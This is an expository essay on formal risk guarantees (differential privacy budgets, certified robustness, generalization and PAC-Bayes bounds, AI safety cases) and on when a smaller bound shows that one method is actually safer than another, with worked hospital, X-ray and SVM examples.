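# When formal safety guarantees are only meaningful as comparisons between methods

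## What a formal guarantee says and when it says nothing

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that, under certain assumptions, a risk cannot exceed a stated limit. Computer scientists prove such limits for many kinds of risk, including the chance that published statistics expose a person, the share of pictures on which an attacker can fool an image classifier, and the error rate of a trained model on new data. Unlike a test, which covers only the attacks and inputs that the testers thought of, a proof covers every case within its assumptions. But the proven limit may be too high to rule out anything of interest, and people often still use it to argue that one method is safer than another.

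Suppose a hospital wants to publish statistics about its patients, and two firms offer software for the job. Both products satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical standard that software usually meets by adding random noise to its results. Each comes with a number, its privacy budget or epsilon (ε), and a proof that including one patient's record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The first product has a budget of 14 and the second a budget of 20. Suppose also that an insurer would have a 1% chance of working out a patient's diagnosis even if the hospital left her record out. With her record included, the proofs cap that chance at about 12,000 for the first product and 4.9 million for the second. No probability can exceed 1, so neither cap limits the insurer's chance. The first firm tells the hospital that its product is "provably safer". (NIST, the US standards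 agency, gives the example of a vendor who goes further and promises that re-identification will be impossible.) The firm's proof is correct and its budget is lower, but the hospital may have learned nothing about which product would expose fewer patients.

The *guarantee*, or *bound*, is the proved upper limit, valid under its stated assumptions. The *true risk* is the actual value of the quantity that the bound limits, and usually nobody knows it. The *slack* is the bound minus the true risk. If a program misreads 2% of new X-rays and its bound is 30%, the slack is 28 percentage points. The hospital has two bounds but doesn't know the slack in either. A bound is *vacuous* if it rules out no outcome worth ruling out. The thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives a plain example, a guarantee that a neural network will misclassify fewer than 500% of new handwritten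 digits.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same analysis. In one run the database D contains a person's real record. In the other, D′, a different record stands in its place and everything else is the same. As Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, set out the definition, a method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible outputs,

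Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ (delta). An old survey technique meets this guarantee. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads; on tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A respondent therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 if that is their true answer and 1/4 if it is not. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, dates the technique to 1965, decades before differential privacy was defined.

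The guarantee can become meaningless if either δ or ε is too large. If δ equals 1/N in a database of N people, a method that publishes one randomly chosen person's whole record satisfies the guarantee, even with ε at zero. Each person's risk is only 1/N, but someone is certain to be exposed. Whether ε is too large depends on the harm in question.

Certified robustness concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into classes such as "stop sign", and attackers who alter an input slightly to change the answer. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, call a classifier f robustly correct on an input x with true label y if

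f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r,

that is, if no change of size r or less can produce a wrong answer. The size within which someone has proved that the answer stays the same is the *certified radius* for that input. The share of test inputs that the classifier gets right, with a proof out to a chosen r, is its *certified accuracy*. If that share is 60 photographs in 100, an attacker who can make only changes of size r can cause errors on at most the other 40. A program that answers "stop sign" to everything also has a certificate, and a perfect one, since no alteration will ever change its answer. If half the photographs show stop signs, its certified accuracy is 50% at every radius. A certified accuracy of 50% on those photographs is therefore worth nothing.

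A generalization bound limits the error of a trained model on data outside its training set. Most such bounds, as Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, describe them, have the form

L_D(h) < L_S(h) + C,

where h is the trained model, L_S its error on the training set S, L_D its error on the whole population from which S came, and C a penalty that grows with some measure of the model's complexity. The inequality holds with high probability over the random draw of the training set. A model with 3% training error and a penalty of 20 points will err on fewer than 23% of new cases. (PAC-Bayes bounds, which get a section of their own, are the best-known family for neural networks.) Gastpar and colleagues count a bound as vacuous if it implies a performance no better than guessing labels at random. With ten digits to choose from, a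 random guess is wrong 90% of the time, so a limit of 95% is as empty as one of 500%, though it looks more respectable.

A safety case is a looser thing, and comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. It has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and the objective may be a number. In their illustrative sketch the developer has to show that

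Pr[the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths in a year] < 10⁻⁷.

The sketch argues that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer splits this into claims that the system stays below certain "red lines" of dangerous capability, and supports each claim with test results rather than a mathematical proof. The limit on the probability of a catastrophe is therefore a guarantee only for a reader who accepts these claims, and it is vacuous if the evidence supports only a limit too high for any regulator to accept. For example, one year of use without a catastrophe, taken alone, supports at 95% confidence only the claim that the yearly probability is at most 95%.

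### Vacuous compared with what

Hsu and colleagues point out that when ε is 20, the privacy inequality constrains only events whose probability without the person's data is below e⁻²⁰, or about one in 485 million. For likelier events, the right-hand side exceeds 1. More generally, if a harm has probability q without the person's data, the upper limit e^ε · q reaches 1 when ε equals ln(1/q). Hsu and colleagues guessed at q for four kinds of study, and their guesses give very different thresholds for ε.

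| Harm that the person fears | Chance without their data | Limit at ε = 1 | ε at which e^ε · q reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer concludes that they smoke | 20% | 54% | 1.6 |
| Their student record becomes public | 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 6.9 |
| Their film ratings become public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.027% | 9.2 |
| Someone unmasks their anonymous account | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0027% | 11.5 |

By this inequality, a budget of 5 gives no useful limit on the smoker's risk, but it keeps the risk to the dissident with an anonymous account below 0.15%, which is quite informative. The difference is due entirely to how likely each harm was to begin with.

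The guarantee still excludes some outcomes past those thresholds, because the definition also holds with the two databases swapped. Hsu and colleagues calculate that for ε = 20 and an event with even odds, the person's data can raise the event's probability to at most 1 − 10⁻⁹. Ruling out only near-perfect certainty would probably not reassure a patient.

The same paper constructs a method to show how weak a guarantee with a large budget can be. There are a million possible records and a targeted individual, J. If J is in the database, the method publishes J's record with probability 0.99 and otherwise some other record at random. If J is absent, it publishes one of the million at random. J's record therefore appears with probability 0.99 in one case and 0.000001 in the other, a ratio of 990,000. Any other given record is about 100 times less likely to appear when J is present than when J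 is absent. Both ratios are below e¹⁴, which is roughly 1.2 million, so the method satisfies differential privacy for every ε of 14 or more. The budget of the hospital's "provably safer" product does not rule out that the product works this way.

The figure of 14 is specific to this example. With only 8,000 possible records, the same trick works at a budget of ε = 9. When Hsu and colleagues planned a study of student data with that many possible records, they capped ε at about 6.7 so that no method of this type could publish a chosen student's record with a probability above 10%.

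Cyffers uses an example about emoji to argue against dismissing all budgets above some modest figure as worthless. Suppose people taking the coin-flip survey choose among 3,790 emoji instead of yes and no. At the old budget of 1.1, a version of the survey adapted to the longer list returns a wrong answer 99.92% of the time. To return the true answer with the old probability of 75%, the budget has to rise to about 9.3, a value that many would call reckless. Cyffers is right that an attacker who sees the response is then no surer of the truth than in the original survey. But the attacker has learned far more, because he started with one chance in 3,790 of guessing correctly instead of one in two. Whether 9.3 is alarming can't be judged from the budget alone, because it depends on whether one cares about how sure the attacker ends up or how much he has learned.

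Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) argue in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* that the guarantee becomes meaningless at large budgets, and that an organization must then measure the risk on the actual output, which formal privacy was supposed to make unnecessary. They prefer k-anonymity, which requires each published record to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others, so that an attacker can match a record to its owner with probability at most 1/k. This limit is meaningful for any k above 1, but it applies only to re-identification, which may not be the risk that matters. They acknowledge that if everyone in a group of k has the same disease, an attacker can learn a person's diagnosis without picking out their record, and that further rules are needed to deal with this.

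Cyffers answers such objections by arguing that privacy risk in context is hard to estimate under any method, and that differential privacy only makes the difficulty visible. That seems a fair defence of the definition, but it is less reassuring about particular products. Privacy budgets add up when a firm analyses the same data repeatedly, and Cyffers reports that Apple's first deployment allowed a budget of 16 per day.

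For language models, the usual baseline is a random guess at the next word fragment. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports losses in bits, where fewer is better and random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits for GPT-2, a small older model. With 200,000 samples to calibrate the bound, the proved limit is 14.84 bits, which is non-vacuous. With 32,000 samples it is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous. The model and its measured loss of 7.37 bits are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the proof and the data used in it. Even the non-vacuous limit is weak. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing blindly among some 29,000 fragments out of about 50,000, whereas the measured loss is equivalent to guessing among about 165.

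### Promise, explanation and ranking

How much a vacuous bound matters depends on what the bound is for. A bound that serves as a promise about one system has to beat a baseline that the user cares about. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove such bounds for language models with billions of parameters, trained further on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Their lower bounds on accuracy are 9–51% above the model's accuracy before the extra training and within 6–11% of its measured accuracy afterwards. This proves that the training helped on new tasks from the same source as the training tasks. To make the bounds provable, Zhu and colleagues had to compress what the model learned, which reduced performance to 84–97% of what ordinary fine-tuning achieves.

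Practitioners still have no standard way to choose ε, the privacy budget in differential privacy, so Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) propose a method in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*. The data holder first decides the highest odds an attacker may have of learning something sensitive after seeing the release, then converts that limit into a value of ε.

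Researchers also use bounds to explain why a method works, and tightness matters less for this purpose. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) observes that anyone who only wants a tight number can measure the error on held-out data. No proof about the model's complexity will do better, but the measurement doesn't explain the result. An explanatory bound should rise and fall with the real gap between training error and true error, for instance by growing when someone corrupts the training labels. It could do that even if it always stayed above 100%. The thesis *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) says that in practice people normally take generalization bounds as a sign that a learning method is sound, and do not quote them to express confidence in a particular trained model.

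There is also reason to expect the slack to persist. Gastpar and colleagues proved that, when models are very flexible relative to the amount of training data, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can stay close to the true error for every training algorithm and data source. Better proofs cannot remove this limit without assuming more about the algorithm or the data.

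The hospital took the two budgets as a ranking of the products. Researchers openly recommend using bounds for comparison. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) presents its bounds as tools for "model selection and comparison", and Cyffers considers the privacy budget most valuable "in comparing and refining algorithms". Even vacuous bounds can be ordered, but their order matches the order of the risks only if the slack, the gap between each bound and the true risk, meets certain conditions. Cyffers gives a reason to doubt that the hospital's two products meet them. A budget comes from the best analysis anyone has managed so far, so a good method with a crude analysis gets a bad number. The product with the budget of 20 may leak less than its rival and simply have a weaker proof.

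## What follows when one bound is smaller than another

Suppose a clinic has to choose between two programs that read X-rays. Program 1 comes with a proof that it misreads at most 30% of new images, and program 2 with a proof that it misreads at most 40%. Write each bound B as the true risk R plus the slack s, so that B₁ = R₁ + s₁ and B₂ = R₂ + s₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

R₂ − R₁ = (B₂ − B₁) − (s₂ − s₁).

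Program 1 is therefore safer exactly when s₂ − s₁ is smaller than B₂ − B₁, which here is 10 percentage points. If both bounds are 12 points too high, the true error rates are 18% and 28%, and the bounds rank the programs correctly. If the first bound is 5 points too high and the second is 25 points too high, the true error rates are 25% and 15%, and the ranking is backwards. The clinic knows the difference between the bounds but not the difference in slack, so anyone who ranks the programs by their bounds is assuming, usually without saying so, that s₂ − s₁ is less than 10 points.

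In practice, the classifier with the smaller bound can have the larger measured error. *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds* (Kääriäinen and Langford, 2005) computes bounds at 99% confidence for several ways of training and testing on the same data. The ordinary method trains on 90% of the examples and tests on the other 10%. The bagging method trains ten classifiers on random resamples of the data, tests each on the roughly 37% of examples missing from its resample, and picks one of the ten at random to classify each new example. With a decision-tree learner on a DNA dataset, bagging had the smaller bound (11.29% against 12.61%) but the larger measured error (8.56% against 7.46%). The order reversed because the slack, the gap between bound and measured error, was 2.73 points for bagging and 5.15 for the ordinary method, a difference of 2.42 points, while the bounds differed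 by only 1.32.

Their results cover 29 combinations of dataset and learner, and in 27 of these the two approaches had different measured errors. The smaller bound went with the smaller error in 12 of the 27, which is no better than tossing a coin. The failures were lopsided, though. In the 8 cases where the ordinary method had the smaller bound, it also had the smaller error every time. In the 19 cases where bagging had the smaller bound, it had the smaller error only 4 times. Bagging keeps more data for testing, which tightens the proof, but this leaves less for training and so tends to make the classifier worse. (Some of the datasets are small, so the measured errors are rough too.)

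This problem doesn't arise when both bounds apply to the same model. If one proof limits a model's error to 30% and another limits it to 40%, the error is at most 30% and the weaker proof can be ignored. In *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, Hellström and Durisi (2022) found no general ordering among several bounds on the same error. They advise computing three of them when the training loss is high and taking the smallest. Taking the smallest requires a small correction if the bounds hold only with high probability, because two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence are guaranteed to hold together with only 90% confidence.

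### When the training terms differ

Complexity penalties alone don't show which of two methods has the smaller generalization bound, because the bound also includes training error. A method with a penalty of 10 points and a training error of 20% has a bound of 30%, while a method with a larger penalty of 15 points but a training error of 5% has a bound of only 20%.

A harder problem is that the training term is often a stand-in for the error rate. Bounds for support vector machines typically start from the hinge loss, and bounds for logistic regression from the log loss. Neither loss falls below the error rate, but both can be well above it. Suppose a classifier gives every training example a score of m = 2 in favour of the correct class, so that it makes no training errors. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is 0. Its log loss in bits, log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ), is 0.18, and its squared loss, (1 − m)²,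 is 1. With a penalty of 10 percentage points, the same classifier has a bound of 10%, 28% or 110%, depending on which loss the proof starts from. When two methods have bounds based on different losses, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the bounds is due to the choice of loss.

The training term also matters for scores that track only the gap between training loss and loss on new data. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 48 networks on drug and protein data and ranked them by their own score, derived from a bound on the curvature of the loss. The score tracked the gap on most tasks, but a network with a small gap can still have a high loss on new data if its training loss is high. On one protein task, the top-ranked network was typically one in which 99.8% of the units were dead and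 which gave nearly the same answer to every input.

### Choosing the smaller worst case

If only an upper bound is known, the true risk could be anywhere from zero to that bound. Program 2 could therefore be better than program 1, even though its bound is 40% and program 1's is 30%. But the bounds do limit how much the clinic could lose by choosing program 1. At worst, program 1 misreads 30% of images and program 2 misreads none. If program 1's bound were 1%, the clinic could lose at most one percentage point, so it could safely choose program 1 without knowing anything about slack.

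When both bounds are vacuous, the method with the smaller bound may be the riskier one. If a hospital has two privacy products with vacuous bounds, an insurer's true chance of learning a diagnosis could be 2% with the smaller-bound product and 90% with the other, or the reverse, or the same with both.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out two rules for choosing between options when one knows only a range for each. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. The minimax-regret rule looks at how far each option could fall short of the alternative, and picks the one for which this shortfall is smallest. If the range for both products is 0 to 100%, both rules give a tie. (The privacy guarantee with the databases swapped does separate the worst cases slightly, at 99.99992% and 99.9999998%, but the hospital would hardly pay extra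 for that.)

The two rules can disagree when there are also lower bounds. Suppose tests show that program 1 misreads at least 20% of images, so its error rate is between 20% and 30%, while program 2's is still between 0% and 40%. Under maximin, the clinic picks program 1, because 30% is less than 40%. Under minimax regret, it picks program 2, because program 2's error rate could be at most 20 points higher than program 1's (40% against 20%), while program 1's could be 30 points higher than program 2's (30% against 0%). If the clinic can divide the images between the programs, it sends 60% of them to program 2 under Manski's formula for minimax regret. So even when the bounds rule something out, always choosing the smaller upper bound reflects one attitude to uncertainty, and reasonable people may prefer another.

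Methods can also tie when their worst cases are known exactly. A computer keeps some data in a small, fast memory and must choose what to remove when that memory is full. Removing the least recently used item usually works better than removing the one that arrived first, but the two rules have the same worst case. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) explains that for every deterministic rule, some sequence of requests always asks for an item that isn't in the fast memory, so every such rule has a worst-case failure rate of 100%. Researchers broke the tie by proving limits on the failure rate that depend on how much the requests repeat recent ones, as real requests tend to do.

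### What can supply the missing premise

The ranking is sound if the slack is no larger for the method with the larger bound. It is also sound if both bounds rise with the true risk in the same way. For example, if each bound were twice the true error plus 10 points, the clinic's 30% and 40% would mean errors of 10% and 15%. The ranking would be right even though the method with the larger bound has more slack. Such assumptions are more plausible when both bounds come from the same proof technique, but a technique can still suit one method better.

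The impossibility result of Gastpar and colleagues is a reason not to assume equal slack in general. It covers estimates of the true error as well as bounds. When the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible a class of models is), no estimate can reliably come within about 12.5 points of the true error in every case. If a bound always had the same slack, subtracting it would give a perfect estimate, so no such bound exists in this setting. Two particular methods could still have equal slack on particular data, but someone would have to show it.

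Gastpar and colleagues also describe a learner that picks the model with the smallest bound from all those with no training errors. In the cases they consider, these candidates always include a model that is right about everything. But when there are too few data for any learner to do well across the possible sources of the data, the model this learner picks will often have a large true error. When it does, the perfect model's bound is at least as large as the bound of the model picked.

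Lower bounds can help show which of two error rates is smaller without any assumption about slack. If program 1 makes 50 errors on 1,000 test images and program 2 makes 100, the 95% confidence intervals for their error rates are about 4–7% and 8–12%. Program 1's interval lies entirely below program 2's. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) calls this relation interval dominance.

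Even when two intervals overlap, one can sometimes settle the order by bounding the difference directly. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads, p, is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Their expected gains range from 1.12 to 2.80 and from 0.93 to 2.78, so the intervals almost coincide. But the first bet's expected gain exceeds the second's by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is positive for every allowed p, so the first bet is better.

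The same can happen with the X-ray programs if the clinic runs both on the same images. Suppose both are wrong on 90 of 1,000 images, program 1 alone is wrong on 5, and program 2 alone is wrong on 25. Their separate intervals, roughly 8–11% and 10–14%, overlap. But if the programs were equally good, the 30 images on which only one was wrong would split at least this unevenly only about 3 times in 10,000. Even without labels, the clinic could count how often the programs disagree, which gives an upper limit on the difference between their error rates.

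A track record can also support a ranking. If the safer program had the smaller bound in 18 of 20 earlier comparisons, the clinic would have some reason to trust the new ranking, since guessing by coin toss would do this well only about once in 5,000 tries. But the earlier comparisons have to resemble the new one. In Kääriäinen and Langford's results, the ranking was right all 8 times the ordinary method had the smaller bound, but someone who relied on that record would have been badly misled when bagging had the smaller bound.

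Finally, someone may prove dominance, which means that one method is at least as safe as the other in every case the guarantee covers. For example, suppose three possible attackers succeed against one product 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and against another 15%, 30% and 90% of the time. The first product is at least as safe against each attacker. A proof that the rates must be in this order would establish dominance even if nobody knew the rates. Manski reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance, but they disagree about how to choose without it.

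### Adding noise to a noisy release

In privacy, one method can dominate another however large their budgets are. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients with a certain disease, plus random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ. Replacing one patient's record changes the true count by at most 1. The sum of independent Gaussian noises is also Gaussian, and their variances add. A count published with σ = 0.2 therefore has the same distribution as a count published with σ = 0.1 plus further independent Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 0.173, because 0.1² + 0.173² ≈ 0.2².

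Anyone who has the less noisy count can make the noisier one by adding noise. An attacker with the less noisy count can therefore run any attack designed for the noisier count, with the same success. This means the best attack on the noisier count can't be more successful than the best attack on the less noisy one. Adding the noise is a form of *post-processing*, an operation on the output that doesn't use the data again. *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling* (2021) gives the general rule that no such operation, random or not, can weaken a differential privacy guarantee. In *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, Su (2024) considers this rule basic enough to be an axiom for any definition of differential privacy.

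For Gaussian noise, the true risk has an exact formula. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, picture an attacker who sees the output and has to decide whether it came from database D or from D′, which differs in one person's record. The difficulty depends on a single number μ, the largest change one person can make divided by σ. (*Gaussian Differential Private Bootstrap by Subsampling* (2025) gives the same relation in the form σ² = Δ²/μ², where Δ is the largest change.) If the attacker accepts a probability α of wrongly answering D′, then his chance of missing a real D′ is at least

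Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. More noise means a smaller μ and so a higher chance of missing, at every α. For example, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm misses D′ 63% of the time when the noise is 0.5, and 91% of the time when it is 1.

| Noise σ | μ | Smallest budget ε at δ = 0.00001 | Attacker's chance of guessing right between D and D′ at even odds |
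|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 92 | 99.99997% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 33 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 69% |

The hospital can use a valid comparison to identify the safer option, but not to establish that either is safe. Privacy budgets of 92 and 33 are both too large to guarantee useful protection, but the count with a budget of 33 is provably at least as private as the one with 92. Its protection is still poor, since the attacker guesses right 99.4% of the time.

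The argument requires the noisier count to replace the other one. If the hospital publishes both, the attacker can simply use the less noisy count. Nor does the argument cover the hospital's two commercial products, because nothing in budgets of 14 and 20 shows that anyone could make one product's output by processing the other's. (A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell says exactly when this is possible for a given pair of databases.)

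### The defence of loose bounds

Many theorists would reply that they ignore a loose bound's constants and look at how it changes with the amount of data, the noise or the size of the model. In the table, this scaling is exactly right because the formula for Gaussian noise has no slack. The scaling of a loose bound supports a weaker claim. Suppose a proof limits a model's error to 400/√n after training on n examples. The limit falls from 400% at 10,000 examples to 200% at 40,000, but the true error could rise from 3% to 5% between them without contradicting the proof. The limit reaches 2% at 400 million examples, so the error must eventually be low, but the scaling doesn't show how the error changes while the bound is vacuous.

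Using scaling to compare two methods is riskier still, for example in research on training models across many machines. In each of R rounds, every machine computes K small corrections to the model, called gradients. In *minibatch SGD*, the machines compute all their gradients for the same version of the model, average them and take one step per round. In *local SGD*, each machine takes K steps on its own before the machines average their models. In *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?*, Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2020) reported that every bound they knew of for local SGD on general convex problems (roughly, those where every local minimum is also a global minimum) was worse than the minibatch bound under typical noise, even though local SGD seems better because it takes many more steps.

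If we ignore constants and a noise term that the methods share, the bound for minibatch SGD with R = 100 rounds of K = 100 steps is 1/R, or 0.01. One of the earlier bounds for local SGD was 1/R^(2/3) + 1/(KR)^(3/5), or about 0.05. Anyone comparing how these bounds scale would have chosen minibatch SGD. *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (2021) notes that dozens of papers had failed to show an advantage for local SGD over simple baselines, often including "thumb-twiddling" SGD, in which each machine computes one gradient per round and then sits idle.

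Woodworth and colleagues then proved that for quadratic problems, where the loss is a bowl with a parabolic cross-section, the term for local SGD is only 1/(KR). In the example that is 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than the minibatch term. The old comparison was wrong for these problems because the earlier proofs gave too loose a bound for local SGD. For general convex problems with enough machines, and ignoring constants, their bounds show that local SGD has a smaller worst-case error than minibatch SGD when K is larger than R, and a larger one when R is larger than K². The minibatch bound was already known to be tight, but upper bounds alone could not show that local SGD is sometimes worse, so they also proved a lower bound on its worst-case error.

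Another defence is that worst-case reasoning suits security, because an attacker will look for the worst case. Roughgarden gives worst-case analysis a "middling grade" for ranking algorithms. One of his examples is linear programming, which businesses use for tasks such as scheduling. The ellipsoid method ranks higher by worst case, because the simplex method can take exponentially long on contrived problems and the ellipsoid method never does. In practice, though, the simplex method is much faster. Roughgarden considers it rather paranoid to assume that the input is chosen to defeat the algorithm, except in security. That exception seems right, because if a company let strangers submit linear programs to its server, someone might well send the contrived ones, and the ellipsoid method's guarantee would then matter.

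But this defence works only if an attacker can reach the bound. The contrived linear programs show that the simplex method can perform as badly as its worst-case bound suggests, whereas a large privacy budget may only reflect a loose proof. If the hospital's product leaks far less in its true worst case than its bound allows, even the most skilled attacker can't make it leak as much as the bound permits.

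## PAC-Bayes bounds as a way to train and choose models

Researchers also use loose bounds to choose and train models. Some compute a bound for each candidate model and keep the model with the smallest bound. Others train a model by adjusting its weights to make the bound as small as they can. The best-known bounds used this way for neural networks come from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct").

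A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomized predictor. Instead of keeping one fixed set of weights, the predictor draws a new set from a probability distribution Q, the *posterior*, each time it classifies something. The researcher must also choose another distribution P, the *prior*, without looking at the training examples. For example, P can be a Gaussian centred on the network's random starting weights, and Q a Gaussian centred on its trained weights. With n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

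kl(r̂, r) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

Here r̂ is the predictor's average error on the training examples, r is its true error, and δ is the chance that the bound fails (it has nothing to do with the δ of differential privacy). The left side measures how far apart the two errors are:

kl(r̂, r) = r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)).

The left side of the inequality is zero when the training error r̂ and the true error r are equal, and grows as they separate. On the right side, KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the predictor Q from the prior P. If Q and P are Gaussians with the same spread σ in every direction, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The logarithm grows with the level of confidence required, but is usually small. The bound on the true error is the largest r that satisfies the inequality. *Bound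 to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) credits the theorem to McAllester in 2003, with a later improvement by Maurer. It also gives a simpler but looser version, in which the true error is at most r̂ plus the square root of half the right-hand side.

Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from 60,000 examples and misreads 2% of them. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is only 9.2, so the KL term mostly determines the bound.

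| KL(Q‖P) | Limit on the true error, kl form | Limit, square-root form |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13% | 22% |
| 150,000 | 93% | 114% |
| 200,000 | 97% | 131% |

The kl form of the bound never exceeds 100%, so a vacuous bound is easy to miss. Random guessing gets 90% of digits wrong, so the bound in this example is informative only if the KL is below about 130,000.

Suppose the first network has a KL of 200,000, and a rival with the same training error has a KL of 150,000. The rival's bound is 93% instead of 97%, which is still worse than random guessing. The difference may also have little to do with what the networks learned. Because the KL is proportional to 1/σ², adding about 15% more noise to both distributions would lower the first network's KL to 150,000 without changing its trained weights. If its training error stayed at 2% despite the added noise, that might be a good sign, since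 a network that depends on very precise weights may have fitted accidents of the training data. But the theorem does not prove that its true error is lower.

The choice of prior affects the bound even more. The same trained predictor could have a KL divergence of 200,000 from one prior and 5,000 from another, which would give error bounds of 97% and 13% even though its true error is the same. When two teams report PAC-Bayes bounds for their networks, the team with the smaller bound may just have a better prior.

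### Choosing settings with the radius-margin bound

The practice of choosing models by a loose bound is older than deep learning's success. In the early 2000s, researchers did it with support vector machines, which map examples into a space with many dimensions and separate two classes with the plane that leaves the widest gap. The distance from the plane to the nearest example is the margin, γ. Suppose n examples fit inside a sphere of radius R and the plane makes no training errors. Remove one example, train on the rest, test on the removed example, and repeat for every example. The share of errors in this leave-one-out procedure is at most

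R² / (nγ²),

for machines whose plane passes through the origin. With 200 examples, a radius of 1 and a margin of 0.05, this *radius-margin bound* is 200%.

Users of support vector machines typically have to choose two settings: a penalty C for training errors, and a width σ that controls how far each example's influence reaches. They usually do this by cross-validation: they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this for each part and each combination of settings. In *Choosing Multiple Parameters for Support Vector Machines*, Chapelle, Vapnik and colleagues (2002) instead adjusted the settings step by step to reduce the R²/γ² bound. On five benchmark datasets, their test errors were within 0.8 percentage points of those from cross-validation, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Cross-validation took 500 training runs per dataset split, while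 minimizing the bound took between 3 and 14 on average.

Chapelle and colleagues wrote that the bound "cannot be used to estimate the test error" and that what matters is whether the settings that minimize it are close to the best ones. Because their method took little computation, they could also tune many settings at once. On handwritten digits, they gave 16 regions of the image separate scaling factors and reduced the test error to 9%, compared with 9.9% for the best single factor.

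Choosing settings with the radius-margin bound was less reliable for L1 support vector machines, which penalize the size of each training error, than for L2 machines, which penalize its square. *Evaluation of simple performance measures for tuning SVM hyperparameters* (Duan, Keerthi and Poo, 2003) found that the bound predicted the best settings very well for L2 machines. For L1 machines, none of the quick-to-compute measures it tested was consistently as good as cross-validation.

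The failures could be severe. In *Radius Margin Bounds for Support Vector Machines with the RBF Kernel*, Chung, Kao and colleagues (2002) fixed C and chose σ by minimizing a version of the bound adapted to L1 machines. On one dataset, the chosen setting gave a test error of 55.9%, compared with 10.4% for the best available setting. On an image dataset, the errors were 25.6% and 1.9%.

Chung and colleagues also tried replacing the L2 bound with tighter ones, which made the choices worse. On the image data, the test error was 3.0% with the original bound and 27.2% with the tightest. The original bound greatly overestimates the error at extreme settings, such as a very large σ, so its minimum stays in the sensible range. The tightest bound had less slack there, and its minimum moved to a very large σ. A loose bound can therefore rank settings better than a tight one if its slack is greatest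 where the true error is high.

Even for L2 machines, the bound did not always work as well as cross-validation. On a problem with about 50,000 training examples, Chung and colleagues got a test error of 2.17% by minimizing the bound and about 1.4% by cross-validation, although minimizing the bound took much less computing time. Practitioners mostly kept using cross-validation and similar methods of repeated testing, which *Empirical Evaluation of Resampling Procedures for Optimising SVM Hyperparameters* (Wainer and Cawley, 2017) describes as the most common way to tune these machines.

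### Training a network on its bound

In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) argued that bounds computed from training data can sometimes directly motivate learning algorithms. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied this idea to neural networks by training a randomized network to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. They obtained a non-vacuous bound for a network with many more weights than training examples.

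Minimizing a bound can help even if the bound stays vacuous. Training by gradient descent depends only on how the bound changes when the weights change, so its level is irrelevant. Adding 500 percentage points to the bound everywhere would make it absurd and leave every training step the same. In the square-root form, the quantity to minimize is

training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

The first term pushes the weights towards fitting the training examples, and the second pulls them back towards the centre of the prior, more strongly the further away they are. (For Gaussians with spread σ, the gradient of the KL is the distance from the centre divided by σ².) This is a form of *regularization*, which means discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely. The noise in the weights has a similar effect. The training loss is an average over many noisy versions of the network,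 so it is high for weights that work only when they are exactly right. Both effects occur whether the bound is 13% or 131%.

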